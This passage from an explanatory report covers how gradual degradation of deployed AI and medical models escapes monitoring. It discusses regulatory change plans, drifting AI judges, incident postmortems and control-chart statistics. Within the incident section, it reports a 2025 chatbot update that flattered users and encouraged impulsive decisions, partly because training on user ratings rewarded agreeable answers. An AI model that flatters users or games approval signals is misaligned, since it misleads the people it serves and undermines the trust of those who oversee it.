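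The 2024 edition recommends that manufacturers compare each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version, and that they describe the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. In one of its examples, a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, and the monitor's sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it should record the failure and not release the change.

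Using both references prevents unlimited bio-creep, but a device can still lose its improvements. Suppose a device's performance improves from 90% to 95%, and each later update lowers it by 0.9 points. With a one-point margin, six of these updates would pass both comparisons, leaving performance at 89.6%. Comparing each new version with the best earlier version would stop the decline after the first update. An appendix to the guidance comes close to this with a question about how manufacturers will evaluate performance against previously validated versions, including the original.

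The guidance leaves the size of the margin to each plan. None of its questions about statistical methods concerns errors that build up over a series of tests, although it includes a question about how manufacturers will avoid bias if they use the same test data repeatedly. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from a plan the FDA has authorised may be breaking the law.

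Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. If the predicate has a change control plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under that plan. So even if those changes made the predicate worse, the standard for the new device doesn't drop.

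This reference can still change, because the modified device can become a predicate once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the modifications. The FDA says it needs to understand the device's current performance when it reviews such a submission, but does not intend to reassess whether the earlier modifications were adequate. Bio-creep could therefore continue from one clearance to the next unless reviewers also compare the device with versions from before the previous clearance.

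## Why a loss may not appear in the monitored signal

A good choice of reference helps only if the monitored number falls when the system gets worse. It may not fall, for four main reasons. Random noise can be larger than the loss. An average can dilute a loss that affects only a few cases. The system can alter the outcomes that its operators use to check it. And the measuring instrument, such as an AI model that grades answers, can change.

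### Noise

In the 500-task example, chance variation in each week's sample was enough to hide a loss of 0.2 points a week. Human ratings add more noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored identical content 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

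In Hong's experiments with walking robots, the detectors missed almost all sensor corruption that grew more slowly than a critical rate. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount each step. Hong tested growth rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step and ran each condition 80 times. The detectors monitored the squared error of a model's predictions. Some looked for a rise in the smoothed error, some for a rise in its variance, and some for individual errors that would have been unusual in the normal period.

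The critical rate depended on the robot as well as the detector. With the smoothed error, it lay between 0.0001 and 0.001 for the Ant robot and between 0.007 and 0.012 for the one-legged Hopper. A larger prediction model made smaller errors but hardly changed the critical rate, because the detector measured each error relative to the usual spread.

Whether a detector fires also depends on the length of the run. The corruption grew by ε per step, reaching 700ε by the end of a run, 700 steps after the drift began. A detector that fires when the corruption reaches size c will fire during the run only if ε is at least c/700. Because the detectors compared errors with a fixed reference, the normal period, runs ten times as long would cut this minimum detectable rate to a tenth.

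Hong also tested corruption that rose and fell in a wave every 100 steps. No detector caught it at any setting, and Hong concludes that periodic drift is inherently invisible to this kind of monitor because the upward and downward errors cancel out. The comparison with steady drift is uneven, however, because the wave never exceeded ε, while the steady drift grew to 700 times ε (7 when ε was 0.01).

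The proposed explanation is doubtful too, since a squared error is positive whichever way the reading is wrong. Hong's best evidence is that the detectors missed the largest wave, which peaked at 0.5, although their most sensitive settings detected steady drift in Ant that had reached only about 0.07. But the claim that no detector responded to the waves is hard to reconcile with the results for a robot called Walker2d. The detectors fired in 12% to 44% of its runs even with almost no drift, so false alarms alone should have made them fire about as often under periodic drift. A fair test would compare steady and periodic drift of the same average size.

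One robot, Hopper, fell before any detector fired. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the corruption began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper fell in about half of its runs with almost no drift, but in more than 99% at nearly every higher rate, so the corruption clearly did harm. These results show that a system can fail before its monitor has enough evidence. They reveal less about slow decline, because a robot that falls after about 25 steps has not declined slowly. The corruption also came entirely from outside, and the robots were not learning from their own behaviour.

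### Averages

If a loss affects a share f of cases, the average falls by f times the loss. A 20-point loss in 5% of cases therefore lowers the average by

0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

Suppose the 500-task system handles twenty equally common types of question and its success rate on one type falls from 90% to 70%. The overall rate falls to 89%, a one-point drop, which is less than the standard error of 1.34 points. If the alert limit is three standard errors below 90%, the chance of an alert in any given week is less than 2%.

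Scoring that type of question separately makes the loss much easier to detect, even though it leaves only 25 tasks a week. The standard error rises to 6 points, but the measured loss rises from one point to 20. A limit three standard errors below 90% would trigger an alert whenever the system got 18 or fewer of the 25 right, which would happen in about two weeks out of three. In general, measuring only the affected group improves the ratio of loss to noise by a factor of 1/√f, where f is the group's share of all cases. If that share is 5%, the factor is about 4.5.

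The operators don't know in advance which group will suffer, so they would need to watch all twenty. A healthy system would then set off at least one false alarm in about one week in six. The operators also need to have defined the right groups. The cases that a model loses first in model collapse may be so rare that a weekly test contains none of them.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this kind of dilution by confining a drop in quality to one topic and one measure, such as helpfulness in creative writing. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when an expensive AI model graded 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of grading.

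### Outcomes that the system changes

Operators often check a prediction against the later outcome. This check is misleading when people act on the prediction, because their actions affect the outcome. Police records showed one form of this problem. In another, a medical model harms patients and its measured accuracy improves.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) uses the example of a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The side effects are serious, so the hospital wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding the treatment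 from the patients who would have benefited.

The usual measure of such a model is the *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table uses invented survival rates to show what happens if half the patients have fast-growing tumours and radiotherapy helps only those patients.

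| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

One in ten patients would have survived six months under the old policy but dies within that time under the new one. The AUC rises because the model predicted those deaths, so a monitor with an alert threshold on the AUC would show an improvement.

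A beneficial model can appear to have failed. Suppose 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. Doctors use a model to find the high-risk patients and give them a drug that cuts their risk to 20%. Both groups now have the same risk, so the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50. If an operator withdrew the model for poor accuracy, high-risk patients would go untreated and more of them would have heart attacks.

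Another common measure is *calibration*, which compares predicted probabilities with actual rates. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show a discrepancy, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do. But good calibration is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it either has not changed anyone's treatment or has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

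Retraining can make a model's predictions match outcomes while the harm it causes continues. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients don't receive it, and they die. A model retrained on the new records gives similar patients a 0% chance. Its predictions now match the outcomes, but they would keep excluding such patients from ECMO even if the treatment improved enough to save many of them.

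Van Amsterdam and colleagues derived their results mathematically and ran numerical experiments on simulated patients. They assume that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, the harmful pattern did not require extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Nobody has established how often the pattern occurs in hospitals.

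Monitoring survival directly would help, but survival can also change because of new drugs or a different mix of patients. Both groups of researchers recommend trials that randomly assign some doctors or hospitals to use the model and then compare patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that these trials can take years. A model that keeps updating may be quite different by the time the results arrive.

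### Judges and raters that change

Many teams use a language model, called an *AI judge*, to grade the output of another AI system. If the judge's provider replaces it with a new version, the scores can change even though the monitored system has not. Li graded the same set of about 1,500 answers with two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Average scores were higher with Gemini 3.5 Flash on four of the five measures, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.07, or 7 points on a 100-point scale, could hide a decline of 0.2 points a week for 35 weeks.

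Changing the judge can change which items rank highest as well as the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, and how much of the top-rated 30% changed.

| New version | Change in average score | Turnover in the top 30% |
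|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within the noise | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover is random, since a judge can score the same proposal differently on two tries. More seriously, the new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. But a monitor that relied on its scores would barely react if the proposals got worse. Rewording the instructions partly fixed the problem, and the same Mistral version could still tell good code from bad.

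Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If every score has moved by the same amount, the operators can adjust for it. If the ranking has changed, they need to rescore the old material with the new judge. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, they shouldn't use it. A newer judge also isn't reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested upgrades in two families of models and found a robust gain between neighbouring versions only in the step from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up.

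Li distinguishes a changed judge from a changed system by having the current judge repeatedly grade a set of anchor answers that people have already scored. The monitored system does not affect these answers, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. With 200 anchor answers and one regraded after every five new items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs of a simulated change towards harsher grading. With 50 anchor answers and one regraded after every twenty new items, it wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of the 60 runs, because the falling scores triggered the main alarm long before the anchor scores showed that the judge had changed.

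All of Li's judge changes were sudden, so the tests don't show how well the method handles a judge that drifts slowly. If the judge and the system both change, the method is designed to report only the change in the judge, and the operators then have to check the system again.

A judge that never changes can still miss a loss. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that such a judge can stop agreeing with people when users start sending it different kinds of cases. People's standards can also drift from the judge's. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) compares 124,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the scores of an unchanging automated rater. Human reviewers stopped rewarding complex vocabulary, probably because AI had made it easy to produce, but the rater kept rewarding it. Overall, the rater agreed with human reviewers about as well as they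 agreed with each other, so a simple agreement check would have missed this difference.

Changing human standards can also make a stable system appear to decline. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) finds that people who rate language models become stricter over time. Its measure of strictness rose by 1.90 points a month among voters tracked for at least a month, and by 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair again. The second figure is more convincing because worse answers can't explain it. The shift was similar across models, so operators can correct for it by having people rate some old, frozen answers alongside new ones. Without that correction, operators can't tell from falling ratings whether the system got worse or its users expect more.

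### Losses that users noticed first

A stable and precise measure can still miss a loss in a quality it doesn't cover. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated radio networks, choosing the signal-processing method with the lowest monitored error could give users worse results. Between 33% and 39% of data blocks failed with this approach, compared with 16% to 17% when one conventional method was used throughout.

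OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

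One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also used these ratings to judge the update in its trial with users. A model that had learned to give agreeable answers was therefore likely to do well in that part of the trial, even if its advice had not improved.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. The case involved both dilution and noise. The first bug began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Even if all of those requests had failed, the model's overall failure rate would have risen by at most 0.8 percentage points. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made the bug worse, and it affected 16% of requests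 at its peak.

A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others had none, which made their reports seem contradictory. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

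OpenAI's developers released a single bad update, and Anthropic's engineers introduced bugs, so neither case was a slow decline caused by the system itself. The cases show that large companies' evaluations can miss losses that users notice, but they don't show how well those evaluations would detect a system that gradually degrades itself.

In autumn 2025, users reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was getting worse, although the main product measures showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a similar investigation there found several small problems and no single cause. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Long sessions also relied more often on automatic summaries of earlier work, and in tests performance fell with each summary.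 Users had meanwhile adopted more complicated setups, so some of the apparent decline may have come from harder tasks.

The problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 were also hard to see in aggregate. Besides lowering the reasoning effort and adding an instruction to keep answers short, Anthropic had introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's record of its reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The deletion bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Developers had caused these problems, as they had in 2025.

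The closest published case to a slow, self-reinforcing change is a verbal habit in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. No evaluation failed in the meantime, and OpenAI traced the cause only after the word's use rose further with GPT-5.4.

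The habit came largely from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's outputs, some containing the rewarded words, became training data and made the words even more common. It found many examples of these words in the training data for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone identified the cause.

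This was a quirk of style, and OpenAI did not measure any loss of quality. Its account also doesn't separate the effect of reusing the model's outputs from that of the original reward. It is therefore good evidence that a habit can grow unnoticed across versions, but weaker evidence that the feedback loop caused the growth.

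## How control charts accumulate weak evidence

Operators can detect a loss too small to show in any single reading by adding up the evidence from many readings. Factories have long had this problem, for example when a cutting tool wears down and the parts it makes slowly drift off size. Their standard solution is the *control chart*, a running plot of measurements with limits that trigger an alert. To set one up, engineers take readings while the process is working properly. The average of these readings becomes the reference, and their standard deviation shows how much chance variation to expect.

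### The three rules

A *Shewhart chart*, named after Walter Shewhart, who introduced control charts in 1924, tests each measurement separately and gives an alert when one is more than three standard deviations from the reference. If the readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this happens by chance 0.27% of the time, so the ARL with no change is 1/0.0027, or 370 checks. In the 500-task example, a weekly score has a standard deviation of 1.34 points, so the lower limit is 86%. The earlier fixed floors were in effect Shewhart charts with only a lower limit.

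A *CUSUM* chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running sum. Let y_t be the number of standard deviations by which reading t is worse than the reference. The rule is

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + y_t − k),

starting from C_0 = 0, with an alert when C_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum tend to fall while the system is healthy. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5. In the 500-task example, the operators would take each week's shortfall below 90%, subtract 0.67 points and add the result to the total. They would never let the total go below zero, and they would investigate when it passed 6.7 points.

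The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies the rule to 15 simulated readings with a reference of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Here the danger is a rise, so y is the number of standard deviations above 50. The first reading is 40.2, so y = −1.96. The sum would be 0 − 1.96 − 0.5 = −2.46, so the rule sets it to zero. From the eighth reading on, the true average is about 1.3 standard deviations higher.

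| Reading | Value | y | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 = 2.98 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 = 4.34 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.34 + 1.14 − 0.5 = 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 = 5.91 |

The sum passes 5 at reading 12, the fifth after the change. A Shewhart chart would have signaled only for a reading above 65, and none of the 15 was higher than 60.7.

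The reset at zero keeps a long healthy period from delaying a later alert. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, explains that a negative sum means only that recent data look healthy, which is no reason to discount later signs of trouble. Without the reset, a system that had been healthy for a year would have a sum of about −26, and a new loss would have to offset all of it before it could trigger an alert.

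An *EWMA*, or exponentially weighted moving average, smooths the readings instead of summing them:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}.

Here x_t is the latest reading and λ is the weight it gets. With λ = 0.2, the newest reading counts for 20% of the average, the one before it for 16%, and the one before that for 12.8%. Once the chart has been running for a while, it gives an alert when z is more than

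Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

from the reference, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading and L sets the width of the limits. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is 0.98 standard deviations away, or 88.7% in the 500-task example. This is much closer to 90% than the Shewhart limit because an average is less noisy than a single score. On the 15 simulated readings, this EWMA gives its alert at reading 10, two readings before the CUSUM, though one short sequence can't show which chart is better.

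### How long each chart takes

A fair comparison of charts averages over many sequences. The table gives each chart's ARL after a sudden, lasting shift, except in the first row, where nothing has changed. A high ARL is good in the first row, and a low ARL is good in the others.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
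| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Half a standard deviation is 0.67 points in the 500-task example. If the system suddenly lost that much, a weekly Shewhart chart would take three years on average to give an alert, while a CUSUM would take about nine months and give fewer false alarms. A permanent drop from 90% to 88% is a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, gives averages for a shift of that size of 16 checks before an alert for the Shewhart chart and just under 6 for the CUSUM.

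The Shewhart chart detects large shifts sooner than the CUSUM, with the crossover near 2.5 standard deviations. After a shift of three standard deviations, the average reading sits exactly on the Shewhart limit, so each check has a 50% chance of triggering an alert and the average wait is two checks. The CUSUM adds only 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 per check on average, so it is typically at its limit of 5 after two checks and has about an even chance of needing a third. That limit prevents false alarms when the CUSUM adds up small deviations, but it also means that a single reading can take the CUSUM from zero to an alert only if it is more than 5.5 standard deviations off.

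Xie and colleagues describe a related proof by Pollak and Krieger that, among charts with the same limit on false alarms, a Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change at the reading where it occurs. This makes it a good defence against a botched update, but it is poor at detecting slow loss. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) supports the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM or EWMA. Doing so produces more false alarms. If the false alarms from the Shewhart chart and the CUSUM in the table never coincided, there would be one about every 206 checks.

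The settings of a chart can matter as much as its type. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives ARLs for EWMA charts with many values of λ, each set to produce a false alarm every 500 checks on average. With λ = 0.05, the chart took an average of 29 checks to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 3.5 to detect a shift of three. With λ = 0.5, it took 89 checks for the smaller shift and 1.9 for the larger. With λ = 1, the chart has no memory and is a Shewhart chart, which took 201 checks for the smaller shift and 2.2 for the larger.

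More elaborate smoothing doesn't seem to help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) tested charts that smooth the average a second or third time and concluded that these charts aren't worth the effort. A plain EWMA can match them when a change is present from the start and does much better when the change comes later.

Operators can also make a CUSUM more sensitive for a short time by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then falls from 10.4 checks to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 checks to 430. This would suit the weeks after a repair or a rollback, when the fix may not have worked. If the system is healthy, the sum soon falls back to zero.

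### The best possible delay

The CUSUM has a stronger justification than these comparisons. Suppose the readings are normal and the operators want to detect a shift of δ standard deviations. The natural measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is after the shift than before it. For a reading that is y standard deviations worse than the reference, it equals

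δ(y − δ/2).

A CUSUM with k = δ/2 adds this quantity at each step, apart from the constant factor δ. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 is therefore a running total of the evidence for a shift of one standard deviation.

After the shift, y averages δ, so each reading contributes δ²/2 on average. This is the *information per observation*, I. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no method can have a delay much shorter than

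delay ≈ ln(ARL) / I,

where the ARL is the average time to a false alarm. The delay here is the average in the worst case, meaning that the change comes at the least convenient time and after the most misleading earlier readings.

With an ARL of 465, the formula gives a delay of 6.14/0.5, or about 12 checks, for a shift of one standard deviation, and 49 checks for half a standard deviation. The CUSUM in the table took 10 and 38. These delays appear shorter than the best possible because the formula keeps only the leading term. A more exact version subtracts a constant from ln(ARL), and that constant matters less as false alarms become rarer.

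The formula is rough at ordinary settings, but it shows how the delay depends on the size of the shift and the false alarm rate. Halving the shift divides the information by four, so the delay becomes four times as long. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6 checks, to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation. To get the same reduction from a Shewhart chart, the operators would have to widen its limits from 3 to about 3.64 standard deviations, which would raise its delay from 44 checks to about 240.

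Lorden showed that the CUSUM reaches the bound as false alarms become very rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate, meaning that no other method with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay. But the proof assumes that the readings are independent, the change is sudden, and the operators know the distribution of readings before and after it. A CUSUM tuned for a shift of one standard deviation is not optimal for a shift half that size, and gradual drift violates the assumption of a sudden change.

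### A rough delay for steady drift

In *steady drift*, the system moves r standard deviations further from the reference at each check. The first reading after the drift begins is off by r on average, the second by 2r, and the jth by jr. The jth reading therefore carries (jr)²/2 units of information, and the total after n readings is

r²/2 × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ r²n³/6.

If an alert comes when the total information reaches ln(ARL), as it does in Lorden's formula, then

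n ≈ (6 ln(ARL) / r²)^(1/3).

This heuristic assumes that the operators know in advance how fast the system will drift and only need to find out when the drift started. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that the underlying principle holds in the limit of very rare false alarms. Their worked example is exponential growth, and they apply the method to new waves of infection in a pandemic.

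A detector that reaches this limit is also more complicated than an ordinary CUSUM, which stores only its current sum. When the size of the change depends on how long ago it began, a new reading can make an earlier starting date more plausible than the previous best estimate. The detector therefore has to store a window of past readings and re-examine them.

In the 500-task example, the system loses 0.2 points a week and the standard deviation is 1.34 points, so r = 0.149. With an ARL of 465 weeks, the formula gives a delay of about 12 weeks. If the system degrades at a tenth of that speed, the delay is about 55 weeks. To see what this means for users, suppose the system handles 10,000 tasks a week.

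| | Losing 0.2 points a week | Losing 0.02 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 weeks | 55 weeks |
| Loss by the time of the alert | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Extra failed tasks by then | about 1,400 | about 3,000 |

The slower drift triggers an alert at less than half the loss, but by then it has caused more than twice as many failures. As the drift rate r falls, the delay before the alert grows as r^(−2/3). The loss at the alert is r times the delay, so it shrinks only as r^(1/3). Accumulated harm is roughly half that loss multiplied by the delay, so it grows as r^(−1/3). An operator who compared only the scores on the day of the alert would conclude that the slower drift was milder.

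### What studies of drifting processes found

Most research on control charts concerns sudden shifts, but a few studies have calculated how charts perform under drift. The table uses figures from Aerne, Champ and Rigdon's *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991). The figures appear in Knoth's documentation for a statistical software package, under *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*. Both charts had an ARL of about 465 with no drift.

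| Drift per check, in standard deviations | Same drift in the 500-task example | Rough formula | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.133) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 points a week | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.133 | 0.18 points a week | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| 0.0133 | 0.018 points a week | 59 | 80 | 45 |
| 0.0056 | 0.0075 points a week | 105 | 137 | 77 |

The rough formula works well for fast drift but overestimates the delay for slow drift, which the EWMA detects in about a quarter less time than predicted. An overestimate is expected, because the formula describes charts with much rarer false alarms. These figures assume that the drift starts at the same time as the chart. In one case that Knoth simulated, with a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per check, a later start made little difference. The average delay was 13.0 checks when the drift began at once and 12.8 when it began at check 51.

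Once the reference is fixed, the choice of chart doesn't matter very much at the speed of the 500-task example. Interpolating between the published figures gives about 14 weeks for the Shewhart chart and 10 for the EWMA. The choice between a fixed reference and a short rolling one makes a much bigger difference.

The choice of chart matters more when the drift is slower. At a tenth of the speed, the delay is about 74 weeks with the Shewhart chart and 42 with the EWMA. Because accumulated harm grows with the square of the delay, the Shewhart chart would allow about three times as many extra failures. Operators who prefer a Shewhart chart can reduce the gap by adding a rule that gives an alert when four of the last five readings lie beyond a closer limit. With the limits widened to compensate for the extra rule, the delay at a drift of 0.0133 falls from 80 checks to 61, compared with 45 for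 the EWMA.

Choosing between a CUSUM and an EWMA hardly matters. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces results for charts with a false alarm about every 1,730 checks. At a drift of 0.01 standard deviations per check, the best of three CUSUMs took 57 checks to signal, and the best of three EWMAs took 56. The settings made more difference. At a drift of 0.001, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 took 231 checks, while one with k = 0.75 took 317. At a drift of one standard deviation per check, the k = 0.25 chart was slower, but only by about one check. Operators who are mainly worried about slow losses should therefore use a small k for a CUSUM or a small λ for an EWMA, and can rely on a separate Shewhart chart for sudden losses.

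If a change is small enough relative to the false-alarm limit, it can go undetected for about as long as the average time between false alarms. In one published comparison, three EWMA charts gave a false alarm every 500 checks on average. With a drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per check, they gave alerts after 424 to 482 checks. The system had lost less than 0.05 standard deviations by then, so an investigator would probably find nothing and call the alert false. Later alerts will come sooner as the loss grows if the operators keep the old reference, but if they reset it to the current level, the chart will measure further loss from zero.

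### References that operators have to estimate

All these run lengths assume that the operators know the healthy system's average and standard deviation exactly. In practice they estimate both from a sample, so the chart's behaviour depends on which sample they drew. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) makes this point about the CUSUM, whose time to a false alarm varies with the random sample used to estimate its reference.

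If the operators of the 500-task system set the reference from ten weeks of scores, its standard error is 1.34/√10, or 0.42 points. If the reference is too high by that amount, a healthy system will seem to have lost about a third of a standard deviation. Based on the published ARLs, a CUSUM would then give a false alarm roughly every 100 weeks instead of every 465. If the reference is too low by the same amount, the system can lose 0.42 points before its average score falls below the reference. A loss of that size takes about two weeks at 0.2 points a week and 21 weeks at 0.02.

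CUSUM and EWMA charts are vulnerable to small errors in the reference because they accumulate them just as they accumulate small losses. The easiest remedy for an AI system is one very large test before release. With 50,000 tasks, the error in the reference would be about 0.13 points. Factories often can't run a test that large, and Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a chart built on estimates generally needs an impractically large sample to behave like an ideal one.

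Errors in the standard deviation can be just as damaging. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example, from a book by Hawkins and Olwell, in which a CUSUM with an estimated variance had a true ARL about a hundred times too large or too small.

The average ARL over many possible reference samples can conceal this problem. Suppose half of all operators underestimate the standard deviation by 10% and half overestimate it by 10%. A Shewhart chart has an ARL of 144 in the first group and 1,034 in the second. The average is 589, which looks better than the intended 370. But the chance of a false alarm in the first 50 checks averages 17%, compared with 13% when the standard deviation is exactly right. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that a longer average ARL can accompany more early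 false alarms. It describes a stricter criterion, under which the ARL may fall below an acceptable minimum for only a small, chosen share of possible reference samples.

The formula for sampling error can understate the noise because it counts only the variation from drawing tasks at random. For 500 tasks, it gives a standard deviation of 1.34 points. If the mix of users also changes from week to week and adds an independent variation of 1 point, the true standard deviation is √(1.34² + 1²), or 1.67 points. A Shewhart chart that still used 1.34 would give a false alarm about every 62 weeks. This is another reason to measure the noise on an unchanged system, as Kaplan recommends.

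Zwetsloot and colleagues also recommend periodically checking whether the reference still describes the process, using recent readings that did not trigger an alert. If the system is degrading slowly, those readings already include the loss that the chart has missed. The check is safe as long as operators investigate any difference from the reference and don't simply adopt the recent average as the new one.

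### Correlated readings

The standard charts also assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the one before, which may not be true of weekly scores. If a difficult topic stays popular for a month, four tests in a row are harder, and a healthy system gets a run of low scores that looks like a lasting drop in performance.

Suppose the correlation between weekly scores is 0.5 for scores one week apart and halves with each additional week. The average of ten scores is then about 1.6 times as noisy as it would be if the scores were independent. A CUSUM or EWMA relies on noise cancelling out over many weeks, so it will give far more false alarms than it was designed to. A Shewhart chart is less affected because it doesn't combine scores, although its false alarms will tend to cluster.

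Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to fit a model that predicts each score from earlier ones and then chart the prediction errors. Operators should use one part of the reference data to fit the model and another to set the limits.

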